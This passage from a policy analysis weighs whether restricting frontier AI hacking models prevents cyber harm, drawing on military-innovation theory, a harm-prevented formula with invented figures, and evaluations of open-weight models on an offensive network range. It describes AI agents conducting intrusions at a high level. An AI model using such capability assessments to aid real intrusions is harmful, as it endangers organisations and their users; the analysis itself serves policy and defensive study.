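There is a decent case for choosing large software companies as partners, because they can protect customers who have never heard of the scheme. One fix from Microsoft reaches a huge number of machines. Anthropic also suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such work, and since October any security team has been able to apply for access. But Anthropic still decides who qualifies, so the worry about power remains.

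Restriction also hinders the people it should protect. OpenAI admits that Astra's checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work. Brockman advises organisations to apply for trusted access before they need it. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't help a small company that doesn't think about AI security until it is attacked.

Responding to Hugging Face's trouble, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, saw "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models do without refusing, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Supporters of restriction could adopt much of this view by filtering only what commodity models can't do. Hugging Face's staff could then have used an American model to analyse the attack on them, while the filters would still have blocked a request for a working browser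 exploit. But the rule would also help beginners, some of whom might never manage to set up an open-weight model if refused. Companies would also have to relax their filters each time a better open-weight model came out.

### Do open models help defenders as much as attackers?

Delangue and SaferAI's Henry Papadatos disagree about this. Delangue told Forlini that attackers ignore guardrails and that open source is the fastest way to give defenders the same capabilities. He also says that a defence built against one attack can stop millions of others. Papadatos thinks this is exaggerated and says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware crew can.

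Attackers and defenders differ mainly in how quickly they can put the same tool to use. Hugging Face is not a typical defender. It works with AI models for a living, and its staff could set up GLM-5.2 during an emergency, which few hospitals could do. Dave Chismon of the NCSC also thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. One likely reason is that mistakes hurt defenders more. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a hospital server can move on to another target, but a hospital whose own agent crashes it may harm its patients.

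In Delangue's favour, the company that makes the hospital's software can use an open model to find flaws and send out fixes, so the hospital doesn't have to do everything itself. Early in November, officials were still seeing fixes surge without a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, which makes Papadatos's view look stronger than it did in the summer.

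Still, they may disagree more in principle than in practice. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier but good enough to read attack logs, which doesn't require the ability to break into a browser. Someone can consistently want models like GLM-5.2 to be open and models like Astra to stay closed. In August, Delangue agreed with Brockman that defenders need both hosted and open models, and said the real danger was an imbalance of power and resources between attackers and defenders.

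Papadatos's position also poses a problem for the companies that restrict their own models. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," Papadatos said, meaning that safeguards matter as much as ability. If so, a slightly weaker model that refuses nothing may be more dangerous than the best model behind good filters, and restricting only the best one would not address the larger risk. Governments or developers would have to limit open-weight releases too. When The Next Web reported the dispute, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of new models reportedly covered only closed models.

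## The view that organisation limits attackers more than tools: adoption-capacity theory

The arguments for and against restriction mostly concern who can get a good model, but a third school holds that a lack of skill and organisation limits attackers more than a lack of tools. If Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 to every criminal, most would still fail to plant hidden access in a power grid, because that work takes trained people who can cooperate in secret for years. On this view, restricting the model would withhold something most attackers couldn't have used.

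The most developed theory behind this view is adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It explains why some military innovations spread to many states while others stay with a few. According to the theory, the spread depends on what an innovation costs per unit and how much an organisation must change to use it. An actor's adoption capacity is the money and organisational ability it has to adopt an innovation.

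### Cost and organisational change

Horowitz studies major military innovations, by which he means large changes in how leading armed forces fight, so a new machine alone doesn't count. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move troops quickly, as Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*.

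An innovation reaches its demonstration point when an early user first shows the world roughly what it can do, as happened with nuclear weapons at Hiroshima. Other states can then adopt the innovation, look for a counter to it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral. Horowitz explains their choices mainly by two requirements for adoption.

Financial intensity is the amount of money and other resources that adoption takes, and it depends mostly on the cost of each unit. It is usually lower for technology that civilians also use.

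Organisational capital is harder to pin down. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* quotes Horowitz's description of it as "a virtual stockpile of change assets". Put more simply, it is an organisation's ability to change its doctrine, training and staffing when the way of fighting changes. Horowitz estimates it from three things:

- **Experimentation.** An organisation that spends more of its budget on trying out new methods has more organisational capital.
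- **Age.** Older organisations have less of it, because more people can veto a change and more careers depend on the current methods. For a national military, Horowitz counts the years since the last change of regime or defeat in a major war.
- **Critical task.** This is what the organisation takes its main job to be. The US Marines define theirs more broadly than the US Army does, which should make it easier for them to adopt something new. During the Vietnam War, the US Army treated overwhelming firepower almost as a goal in itself. It measured success in bodies and struggled to learn counterinsurgency.

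Horowitz judges how much organisational capital an innovation requires by how much its first user had. A state that tries to adopt the innovation should succeed if it has enough money and organisational capital, and fail if it is short of either. Lin-Greenberg's MIT lecture slides, *Emerging Technology + International Security*, list the theory's prediction for each combination.

| Cost per unit | Organisational change | Spread | Effect on the balance of power | Example |
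|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Small; the first user's lead is short | Chemical warfare |
| High | Low | Medium | Favours existing powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Threatens existing powers; the lead lasts longer | Blitzkrieg, suicide bombing |
| High | High | Slow | Large and lasting | Carrier warfare |

Leading powers tend to be rich, so an expensive innovation that is easy to absorb helps them stay ahead. They are not especially good at reorganising, and they often have the most invested in the old way of fighting. A cheap innovation that demands a lot of change can therefore help a newcomer overtake them.

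### Battlefleets, carriers and nuclear weapons

Horowitz rates battlefleets as medium on both cost and organisational change. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a fast, big-gun battleship that made all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany started behind, but it had no large old fleet to rebuild or abandon, which helped it gain on Britain, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

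Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and a lot of organisational change. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best at fighting with battleships and saw the new ship mostly as a way to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they realised that a carrier could attack on its own with its aircraft. Other navies found carriers very hard to copy even after seeing them work, because a navy has to launch and recover aircraft at sea and coordinate the carrier with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018 China had worked on carriers for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Most countries have preferred to invest in submarines and missiles that can threaten a carrier.

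Nuclear weapons cost a great deal, but even a crude bomb is so destructive that a state can benefit from it without reorganising its forces. Horowitz therefore treats money as the main barrier, and expects more states to be able to afford nuclear weapons as knowledge spreads and costs fall. Many states that could have built a bomb chose to rely on an alliance with the United States instead.

The Yale reviewer points out that North Korea built a nuclear weapon despite having one of the world's poorest economies. Perhaps a state that wants a weapon badly enough will find the means. Horowitz's theory is about ability and barely covers motive, so it can't predict on its own who will try to get a weapon.

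The reviewer also warns of circular reasoning. If organisational capital is defined vaguely, analysts may conclude that a state had enough of it because the state succeeded. The same mistake is easy to make with hackers. Poor organisation can explain a gang's failure to get much out of a powerful model only if someone could have measured the gang's organisation beforehand.

### Suicide bombing

Horowitz's fourth case, suicide bombing, is the closest to criminal hacking because it involves small groups and a cheap weapon. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), he cites an estimate of $150 for a bomb. Organising the attacks is much harder than buying the bombs, because a group must find people who are willing to kill themselves, change how it recruits and trains, and accept that it will lose members in every attack.

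Under adoption-capacity theory, groups with long experience of other methods should find suicide bombing difficult to adopt, and several did. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA were among the leading armed groups before the 1980s, and none adopted it in the years after it appeared. Fatah, the largest Palestinian faction, did not start until the second intifada, which began in 2000, years after the younger Hamas had.

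Horowitz also tested the idea statistically. He started with a database of 823 groups and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. He measured each group's age in years from its founding to 2006. Religious groups up to five years old had a 50–60% probability of adopting suicide bombing. The probability was 27% at 15 years and 15% at 22 years. His coefficients imply that each extra year cut a religious group's odds of adoption by about 10%. For other groups, the probability never exceeded 7.5% in the first five years, and age made no significant difference.

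He thinks religious groups differed because they had contacts they could learn from. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it still sent operatives to study with Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had made suicide bombing famous, before it bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998. Hamas members apparently learned from Hezbollah too, after Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon in 1992. Part of what both groups needed was tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down.

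### Could not, or did not need to?

Two other political scientists, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, reanalysed the same case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it doesn't support the theory. Horowitz replied, and they answered him in *Authors' Response* (2015).

Their most damaging criticism is of how he measured groups' ages. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year counts as 23 years old in his data, while one that formed in 2005 and collapsed as quickly counts as one year old. Neither had time to become bureaucratic. The variable therefore measures when a group was founded. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These groups may have adopted the tactic because it was famous by then, or even formed in order to use it.

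The Gillis also object that Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to do so. Some may not have needed it, since a group that can hit its targets with ordinary bombs and guns has little reason to sacrifice its members. To measure this need, the Gillis counted the armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting. Groups that faced more heavily armoured opponents were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. Once the Gillis accounted for armour, age was no longer significant at the usual 5% level in seven of their nine models. They also tried a group's size in place of its age. If large organisations are too rigid to change, size should have reduced adoption, but it either made no difference or increased it.

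Horowitz answered that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, and that counting tanks doesn't show how well a country guards those. He also pointed to Hamas's attacks on unhardened Israeli buses. The Gillis found that 64.5% of suicide attacks hit security targets, 12.2% political ones and 23.3% civilians, so about three-quarters fit their explanation. But they admit their measure is imperfect, and it stops in 2001, just before the tactic's most prominent decade.

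Horowitz's statistical result is therefore weak, because he can't separate a group's rigidity from the period in which it formed. The wider theory holds up better, since the Gillis themselves say that organisation matters for military innovations in general. Their paper *The diffusion of drone warfare* drew on Horowitz's work and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt advanced drones.

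Their objection applies to AI because an attacker who isn't using a frontier model may be unable to get one, unable to make use of it, or able to manage without it. A restriction deserves credit only if the attacker could not get the model and would have used it. An attacker's reason for not using a frontier model can also change. Many criminals now rely on machines whose owners haven't installed old fixes. If owners start patching within hours, as the NCSC wants, those criminals will have more reason to seek a better model, just as armed groups facing armoured opponents had more reason to adopt a costly tactic. Better defence could therefore make restriction more useful.

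### Why stolen plans are not enough

Gilli and Gilli (2019) make their own case that know-how limits imitation in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They dispute the common belief that a rising power can cheaply copy what its rivals spent decades developing, and compare Germany's imitation of *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

Germany took three to five years to match the new warship design, although it had little more than a decade of experience in building warships and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. Its steel and chemical industries could supply much of what it lacked, and the knowledge needed at the time was simple enough to write down and pass on. China had far better access to foreign technology, including through espionage, yet twenty years after it began developing its stealth fighter, the aircraft was still inferior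 to the F-22.

The Gillis attribute this to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and a small fault in one can cause trouble in another. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so even a senior defector could explain only a fraction of it. An imitator also needs absorptive capacity, the Gillis' term for the laboratories, skilled workers and accumulated experience needed to use someone else's information. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't precise enough to produce them. The United States once spent ten years and over $90 million relearning how to make a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

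In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli said that political scientists most often objected that where there is a will, there is a way. He replied that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the argument in *Correspondence*. The Spectator's opinion piece *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* argues that China has since caught up with the West or overtaken it.

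How much of this applies to AI depends on what the attacker wants to copy. Model weights are a finished product, so someone who steals or downloads them needs only suitable hardware to run the model, whereas someone who steals the plans for a fighter jet still has to build it. Developing a rival model from scratch is harder, but Chinese companies have done it with a lag of months, which is much closer to Germany's experience with battleships than to China's with stealth aircraft.

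The Gillis' argument applies better to running an intrusion. An intruder has to judge which activity will alarm a particular network's staff, or what changing a setting in a particular substation will do. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and having the best model doesn't automatically provide it.

The history of drones is a reason not to rely too heavily on such arguments. Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". Three years later, Russia invaded Ukraine, and cheap drones became central to the war. The Gillis had good evidence that advanced drones were hard to adopt, but simple ones proved useful in ways that were much easier to adopt. Commodity models could surprise people in the same way if attackers find uses for them that need little skill.

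### AI as an enabling technology

Horowitz applied his theory to AI in 2018. He compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which are useful in many machines, and called it an enabler rather than a weapon. He thought the speed of its spread would depend on where the important advances came from. If military uses stayed close to commercial ones, companies would copy one another and publish some of their tools, and nobody would keep a lead for long. If the important uses came out of military research, or needed computing power that only the richest could afford, the first adopters would keep their advantage.

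Horowitz also separated the cost of training a model from the cost of running it. Training takes expensive hardware, but the finished model is software, which spreads more easily and needs far less power to run.

For hacking, the commercial scenario has largely come true. Attackers use general models that companies trained for ordinary customers, and even long runs are cheap. Financial intensity is therefore low for anyone with access, so the main thing to estimate is the organisational demand.

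That demand varies with the use. One of Horowitz's examples is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video. It was fairly easy to adopt because it didn't threaten any high-status job or change how the armed forces worked. AI that coordinates a battle would be much harder to adopt because it would require new specialists and new routes to promotion. Among attackers, a model that writes phishing emails resembles Maven, while an agentic offensive framework changes who does the work and what the remaining people do.

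In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023) study electricity as a precedent for AI and expect AI's military effects to be broad but slow. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes military power partly by raising productivity in the wider economy, and that it favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. The history of factories shows why this takes time. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The bigger gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings to suit.

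Criminals may not need to wait decades. A crew of ten has no building to rearrange, and it can use agent software that ordinary programmers have already made reliable. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported took about three months. But those attacks used old weaknesses, and the longer delay could still apply to operations that require attackers to work in a new way.

### What the theory predicts for attackers

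Horowitz's theory predicts that a tool that is cheap and needs little reorganisation will spread quickly, give its first users only a brief lead, and have little overall effect on who is powerful. For example, a phishing crew that has been paying a translator can use a model instead without changing the rest of its business. For attacks of this kind, the theory supports Uren's view that restriction achieves little.

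A tool that is just as cheap may be useful only to a large, disciplined staff. A model might find a zero-day in the equipment that controls a power station, but an attacker who wants to cause a blackout at a chosen moment may also need engineers who understand the plant, people who maintain hidden servers for years, and managers who can stop subordinates from acting too soon. Only a few of the many groups with the model could then use it for such an attack.

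Suppose 1,000 groups want to carry out such an attack, but only 20 are organised enough to do it (the numbers are invented). Even a perfect restriction can stop at most those 20. If 15 of them can find zero-days themselves or buy them, it stops five. The best-organised groups also tend to have the best alternatives, so restricting the model may have little effect on them or on the least organised groups. It matters most for groups in between, which are organised enough to use a frontier model but not capable enough to do without it.

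The theory also suggests who should adopt agentic frameworks first. Horowitz would expect the first adopters to be young crews that see their job as making money by any method. He would expect more resistance in an old unit whose senior people owe their rank to breaking into networks by hand, or in an intelligence service that defines its task as staying invisible and distrusts noisy AI agents. The Gillis' reasoning instead predicts adoption wherever defences are strongest, regardless of the group's age. The most dangerous account in Anthropic's data used such a framework against government and infrastructure targets, which fits the Gillis' prediction a little better, but one case can't settle the question. Better tests would need evidence on low-skill criminals and on state cyber forces, which have their own scholarly literature.

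### Where the analogy is weak

These theories are based mostly on states and armed groups at war. A criminal who can't write malware or launder money can pay someone else to do it, whereas a navy can't hire someone to run a carrier fleet. The criminal may therefore need much less organisation than the whole attack requires. The closest equivalent in Horowitz's theory is a state that relies on an ally, but he thought armed groups were usually too small to protect one another in this way.

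Mistakes also matter less to ransomware criminals than to the makers of a stealth aircraft. A loose screw can make the aircraft visible to radar, and a faulty line of code can kill its pilot. A ransomware crew can try another company the same afternoon, so it can get by with a method that fails nine times in ten. The Gillis' account of complex weapons fits a state unit targeting one particular power grid better than it fits these criminals.

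The largest difference is that AI may supply some of the missing organisation. Unlike an aircraft carrier, which needs a trained crew, an AI agent can plan an operation, write the tools and carry out the steps itself. Horowitz noted in 2018 that countries with plenty of money but few potential soldiers, such as Australia and Israel, could use AI in place of people. A criminal with some money but no accomplices is in a similar position.

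In 2019 the Gillis wrote that the available evidence suggested AI could only complement human creativity and intuition. But since then, GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on AISI's hardened corporate network has shown that an agent can do work that used to take a team of skilled people.

Agents may also make personal contact less important. *Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns*, a thesis on armed groups, found that suicide bombing spread between 1981 and 2000 through groups that shared social ties, and examined whether the internet had made such ties unnecessary. A model that can answer a beginner's questions, or do the job itself, would make these ties even less necessary.

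But agents replace some parts of an organisation better than others. Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. It also can't make accomplices trust one another, keep them quiet after an arrest, or decide whether a government should use its access to a rival's grid. Attackers' need for staff is probably falling fastest in the middle of an attack, when they spread from machine to machine, and more slowly in the surrounding work.

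This could reverse the theory's lesson about restriction. Suppose a frontier agent reduces the staff needed to attack a power station, so that 200 of the 1,000 groups in the earlier example could now manage it. If only the same 15 have another way, withholding the agent stops 185 groups, whereas withholding the earlier model stopped five. Weak organisation would no longer be a reason to think that restriction is unnecessary. But those 185 groups would be stopped only until a commodity agent could do the same work.

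## How to calculate what a restriction prevents

The harm a restriction prevents depends not only on how many groups it stops, but also on how often they would attack, how much damage they would do and how long the restriction holds them back. One formula combines these inputs. Nobody knows most of them precisely, but two people who disagree about restriction can use the formula to identify which inputs they disagree about.

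### Marginal risk

The usual method comes from the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, wanted to know how much harm such a model adds to what people could already do with closed models, web search or older software. They proposed six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens already, without open models.
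3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The team applied this method to the automated search for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low because attackers already had free tools for the job, defenders could run the same tools first, and the team knew of no attacker who had succeeded at it with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open models had made the images much easier to produce and good defences were hard to find.

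The conclusion about hacking dates from February 2024, long before models like Mythos and Astra, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The method has held up better, and in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness. But people often skip the comparison with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven misuse studies they checked, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically.

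To judge a restriction on a frontier model, we make the same comparison but use a commodity model as the baseline. We ask what attackers can do with the frontier model that they couldn't do with the commodity one.

The baseline can rise as new models are released. Suppose a gang succeeds 5% of the time, and each new open-weight model raises that rate by half a percentage point. Each release looks harmless compared with the last one, but after ten releases the rate is 10%. Attackers can therefore do a lot of harm even when the newest model adds little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns about this kind of accumulation. OpenAI judged the marginal risk of its open-weight model gpt-oss to be small, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) advises developers to check the absolute risk as well.

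### The formula and an example

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model. The last term below covers the corresponding downsides of a restriction.

Harm prevented = Σ [ N × (F − C) × L × D × T ] − S

The sum (Σ) runs over classes of attacker, and for each class:

- N is the number of attempts per year.
- F and C are the success rates with the frontier model and the commodity model.
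- L is the average loss per successful attack.
- D is the share of attackers whom the restriction really keeps out, or one minus leakage.
- T is the lag in years.

S is the harm that follows from shutting out defenders.

The closest published version of this calculation is in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI project. It multiplies the number of attackers by attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage. The paper suggests a further factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the model, but leaves it out because determined attackers could get around most safeguards at the time. A calculation meant to judge a restriction has to include that factor.

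The example below divides attackers into people with little skill, criminal groups and states, as *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) also does. All the numbers are invented, and the lag is half a year.

| Attackers | Attempts per year | Success, frontier | Success, commodity | Loss per success | Share kept out | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
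| Low-skill crews | 10,000 | 2.2% | 2.0% | $100,000 | 80% | $0.8m |
| Ransomware groups | 1,000 | 8% | 5% | $2m | 60% | $18m |
| State units | 100 | 15% | 5% | $50m | 30% | $75m |

The ransomware groups succeed in 80 of their 1,000 attempts with the frontier model and 50 with the commodity model, so the frontier model adds 30 successes and $60 million in losses a year. A restriction that keeps out 60% of the groups prevents $36 million of those losses a year, or $18 million over the half-year lag.

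The three rows add up to $93.8 million. State units make fewer than 1% of the attempts but account for 80% of the harm prevented, even though most of them still get the model. Over the half-year, the restriction prevents about 12% of successful attacks and about 20% of the damage.

We still have to subtract the harm from shutting out defenders. If security teams without access would have used the model to stop two state attacks that each cause $50 million in damage, the restriction does more harm than good.

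### Changing the numbers

Halving the lag halves the total, to $46.9 million. Halving any other factor that applies to every row has the same effect, so an error in the lag changes the total as much as the same percentage error in every loss figure.

The total also covers only one model. If a company releases a better model every six months and restricts each one, the reduction in misuse can recur, even though each restriction only causes a delay.

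The formula holds the number of attempted attacks fixed, but a better model might well raise it, because attacks that succeed more often are more worth attempting. Suppose ransomware groups would make 1,500 attempts a year with the frontier model and 1,000 without it. The model then adds 70 successes instead of 30, and the harm prevented in that row rises from $18 million to $42 million. Murray and colleagues estimated AI's effects on attempts, success and damage separately, and found that none of them consistently mattered most.

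Their results also give a reason to doubt the row for state units. They modelled nine kinds of attack with the AI available in late 2025. Phishing by amateurs gained the most from AI, while the estimated harm from espionage by the most capable states fell, partly because AI tools seemed likely to hinder skilled teams. This is weak evidence about today's models, because the espionage estimates came from a language model simulating security experts, and the baseline was attackers with no useful AI. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, their estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the language model's. Still, the fact that states do the most damage doesn't mean they gain the most from a better model.

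Very different risks can also have the same average loss. An average of $50 million could mean that every successful state attack costs about that much, or that one in a hundred costs $5 billion and the rest almost nothing. In the second case, a restriction that prevents one or two state attacks will usually save almost nothing and occasionally save billions, so a few years without a very costly attack would be little evidence of whether it was working.

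### How tools and organisation combine

If poor organisation holds state units at a 5% success rate whichever model they use, the $75 million drops out of the total, which falls to $18.8 million. This assumes that the scarcer of the two ingredients limits success, so a unit with nobody who understands power stations gains nothing from better software.

Alternatively, the effects of tools and organisation may multiply. A better model would then help every group in proportion to how well organised the group is. To compare the two rules, we can score tools and organisation from 0 to 1 and suppose that the commodity model scores 0.2 and the frontier model 0.6.

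| Group's organisation | Result if the scarcer one sets the limit | Result if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | stays at 0.1 | rises from 0.02 to 0.06 |
| 0.5 | rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | rises from 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 0.9 | rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | rises from 0.18 to 0.54 |

The rules differ most for badly organised groups, which gain nothing from the frontier model under the first rule but triple their results with it under the second. In the dollar example, state units with half the assumed organisation would, under the multiplication rule, succeed 7.5% of the time with the frontier model and 2.5% with the commodity one. Restriction would then prevent $37.5 million of harm in that row instead of nothing.

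Multiplying the probabilities of each step seems the better default for an intrusion, because the attacker has to get through every stage. Murray and colleagues do this for the same reason, with each probability conditional on success in the step before. Economists call a process like this an O-ring production function, which *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) uses for projects that succeed only if all their tasks do.

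If an attacker has a 60% chance of success at each of five stages, multiplying those chances gives the whole attack a 7.8% chance. A model that raises one stage to 90% lifts this to 11.7%. If another stage has only a 2% chance, the same improvement lifts the total from 0.26% to 0.39%. Both totals rise by half, but the second gains only 0.13 percentage points, so one very weak stage can look like a hard limit on the attack even though the chances multiply.

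The number of stages at which AI helps is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) similarly argues that the share of a job's steps that AI can do may be misleading when those steps depend on one another.

An agent that replaces staff as well as tools changes both scores. If it triples each one, their product is nine times as high.

### What defenders do with the time

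So far the formula counts defenders only as a cost. But if some defenders have the restricted model and use it to fix flaws, they also provide a benefit that outlasts the lag. Suppose their fixes reduce ransomware groups' success rate from 8% to 7% for a year after an equally good commodity model comes out. That prevents ten successful attacks and saves $20 million, slightly more than was saved by denying the groups the restricted model.

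*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models this as a game in which an AI company chooses when to release a model, and then an attacker and a defender race to exploit or fix the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a published fix. The defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it.

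When attackers and defenders moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders were barely better off. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders alone for 24 weeks brought the frequency back to 0.27. Withholding the model from everyone gives defenders no such advantage, since both sides keep the models they had. The results depended most on how fast defenders could write and test fixes.

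The model tends to overstate the benefit of restriction because it assumes that no attacker gets the new AI model during the 24 weeks. It also relies on language models' estimates of how quickly each side works.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, allows for attackers who find another way. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year, attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of λ, and the restriction lasts τ years, the chance that a defender is protected in time is:

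μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's illustrative example, defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year. A six-month restriction then gives a defender about a 60% chance of being protected in time. If defenders instead take two years and attackers three months, even a year-long restriction gives only an 11% chance, and extending it hardly helps.

Commey shows that restriction gives attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. For example, a well-funded attacker may steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or run a foreign model while a hospital waits for approval. Restriction may still be worthwhile if it stops many casual attackers who would never look for a substitute.

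Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders early access before a public release in 31%, keeping the model restricted in 18%, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 7%. These figures depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, keeping the model restricted was best in 32%. Until someone measures the inputs, we can't use Commey's analysis to decide whether to restrict a model.

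### The questions that divide the three views

The disagreement comes down to five questions, each about a part of the calculation.

1. **How long is the lag?** Critics of restriction expect it to be too short to matter, and supporters expect it to be long enough to prepare. The gap between release dates is only a first estimate, because attackers also need to get the substitute running. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its open-weight Kimi K3, which a state can obtain more easily than a small crew can.

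2. **What do attackers use?** If they mostly rely on stolen passwords and old flaws, the two success rates are nearly equal and restriction prevents little. Supporters can accept this for most attacks, as long as the gap is large for the few that do the most damage.

3. **Does organisation bind?** Adoption-capacity theory suggests that many groups would gain little from a better model. The answer has to come separately for each class of attacker, and it may change once agents can do the work of missing staff.

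4. **How much leaks, and to whom?** The attackers who do the most damage are probably also the best at getting around a restriction. But high leakage doesn't make a restriction worthless. In the example, leakage to state units would have to reach about 93% before keeping them out was worth no more than keeping out the ransomware groups.

5. **What do defenders do with the time?** Supporters need defenders to find flaws and get the fixes installed before attackers catch up. Critics expect restriction to keep many defenders from doing so.

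## How far commodity models trail the frontier

The lag is the easiest part of the calculation to measure, because testers can give a new open-weight model and older closed models the same tasks and see which closed model it matches. AISI used this method in its July 2026 estimate, which put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lag was longer for long attacks than for short tasks, and a lag in months doesn't measure how much less a commodity model can do.

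### Short tasks and a whole network

AISI started with 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw, taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking weak encryption. It graded the tasks by the expertise they require. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years' experience in security, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

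GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The expert level had only eight tasks, which is too few to reveal a small difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI then ran the models on "The Last Ones", its simulated company network, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. The steps include scouting the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it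 and was not a frontier model even then.

### Why the lag is longer for long attacks

Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 95%. Over 32 steps, the first would finish 52% of its attacks and the second 19%.

AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of its plan. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* favours the second explanation, finding that open-weight models fall short more in staying coherent over a long operation and recovering from setbacks than in basic security knowledge. AISI also treats its network result as weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has only a few simulated networks.

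The real lag on long attacks may be even longer. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, and AISI deliberately planted a route to the database. A model that tries fifty wrong commands before finding the right one gets the same credit as one that finds it immediately, but on a monitored network only the second might go undetected.

AISI also didn't tune its set-up to get the best out of the open-weight models, which favours the closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, in late 2024, the best software around a model raised success rates on ordinary programming tasks by almost 40% over a basic set-up, though the difference has since shrunk. A skilled attacker with a good agentic offensive framework might therefore get more from GLM-5.2 than AISI did.

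### What an attack costs

A full-length run on The Last Ones cost between $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

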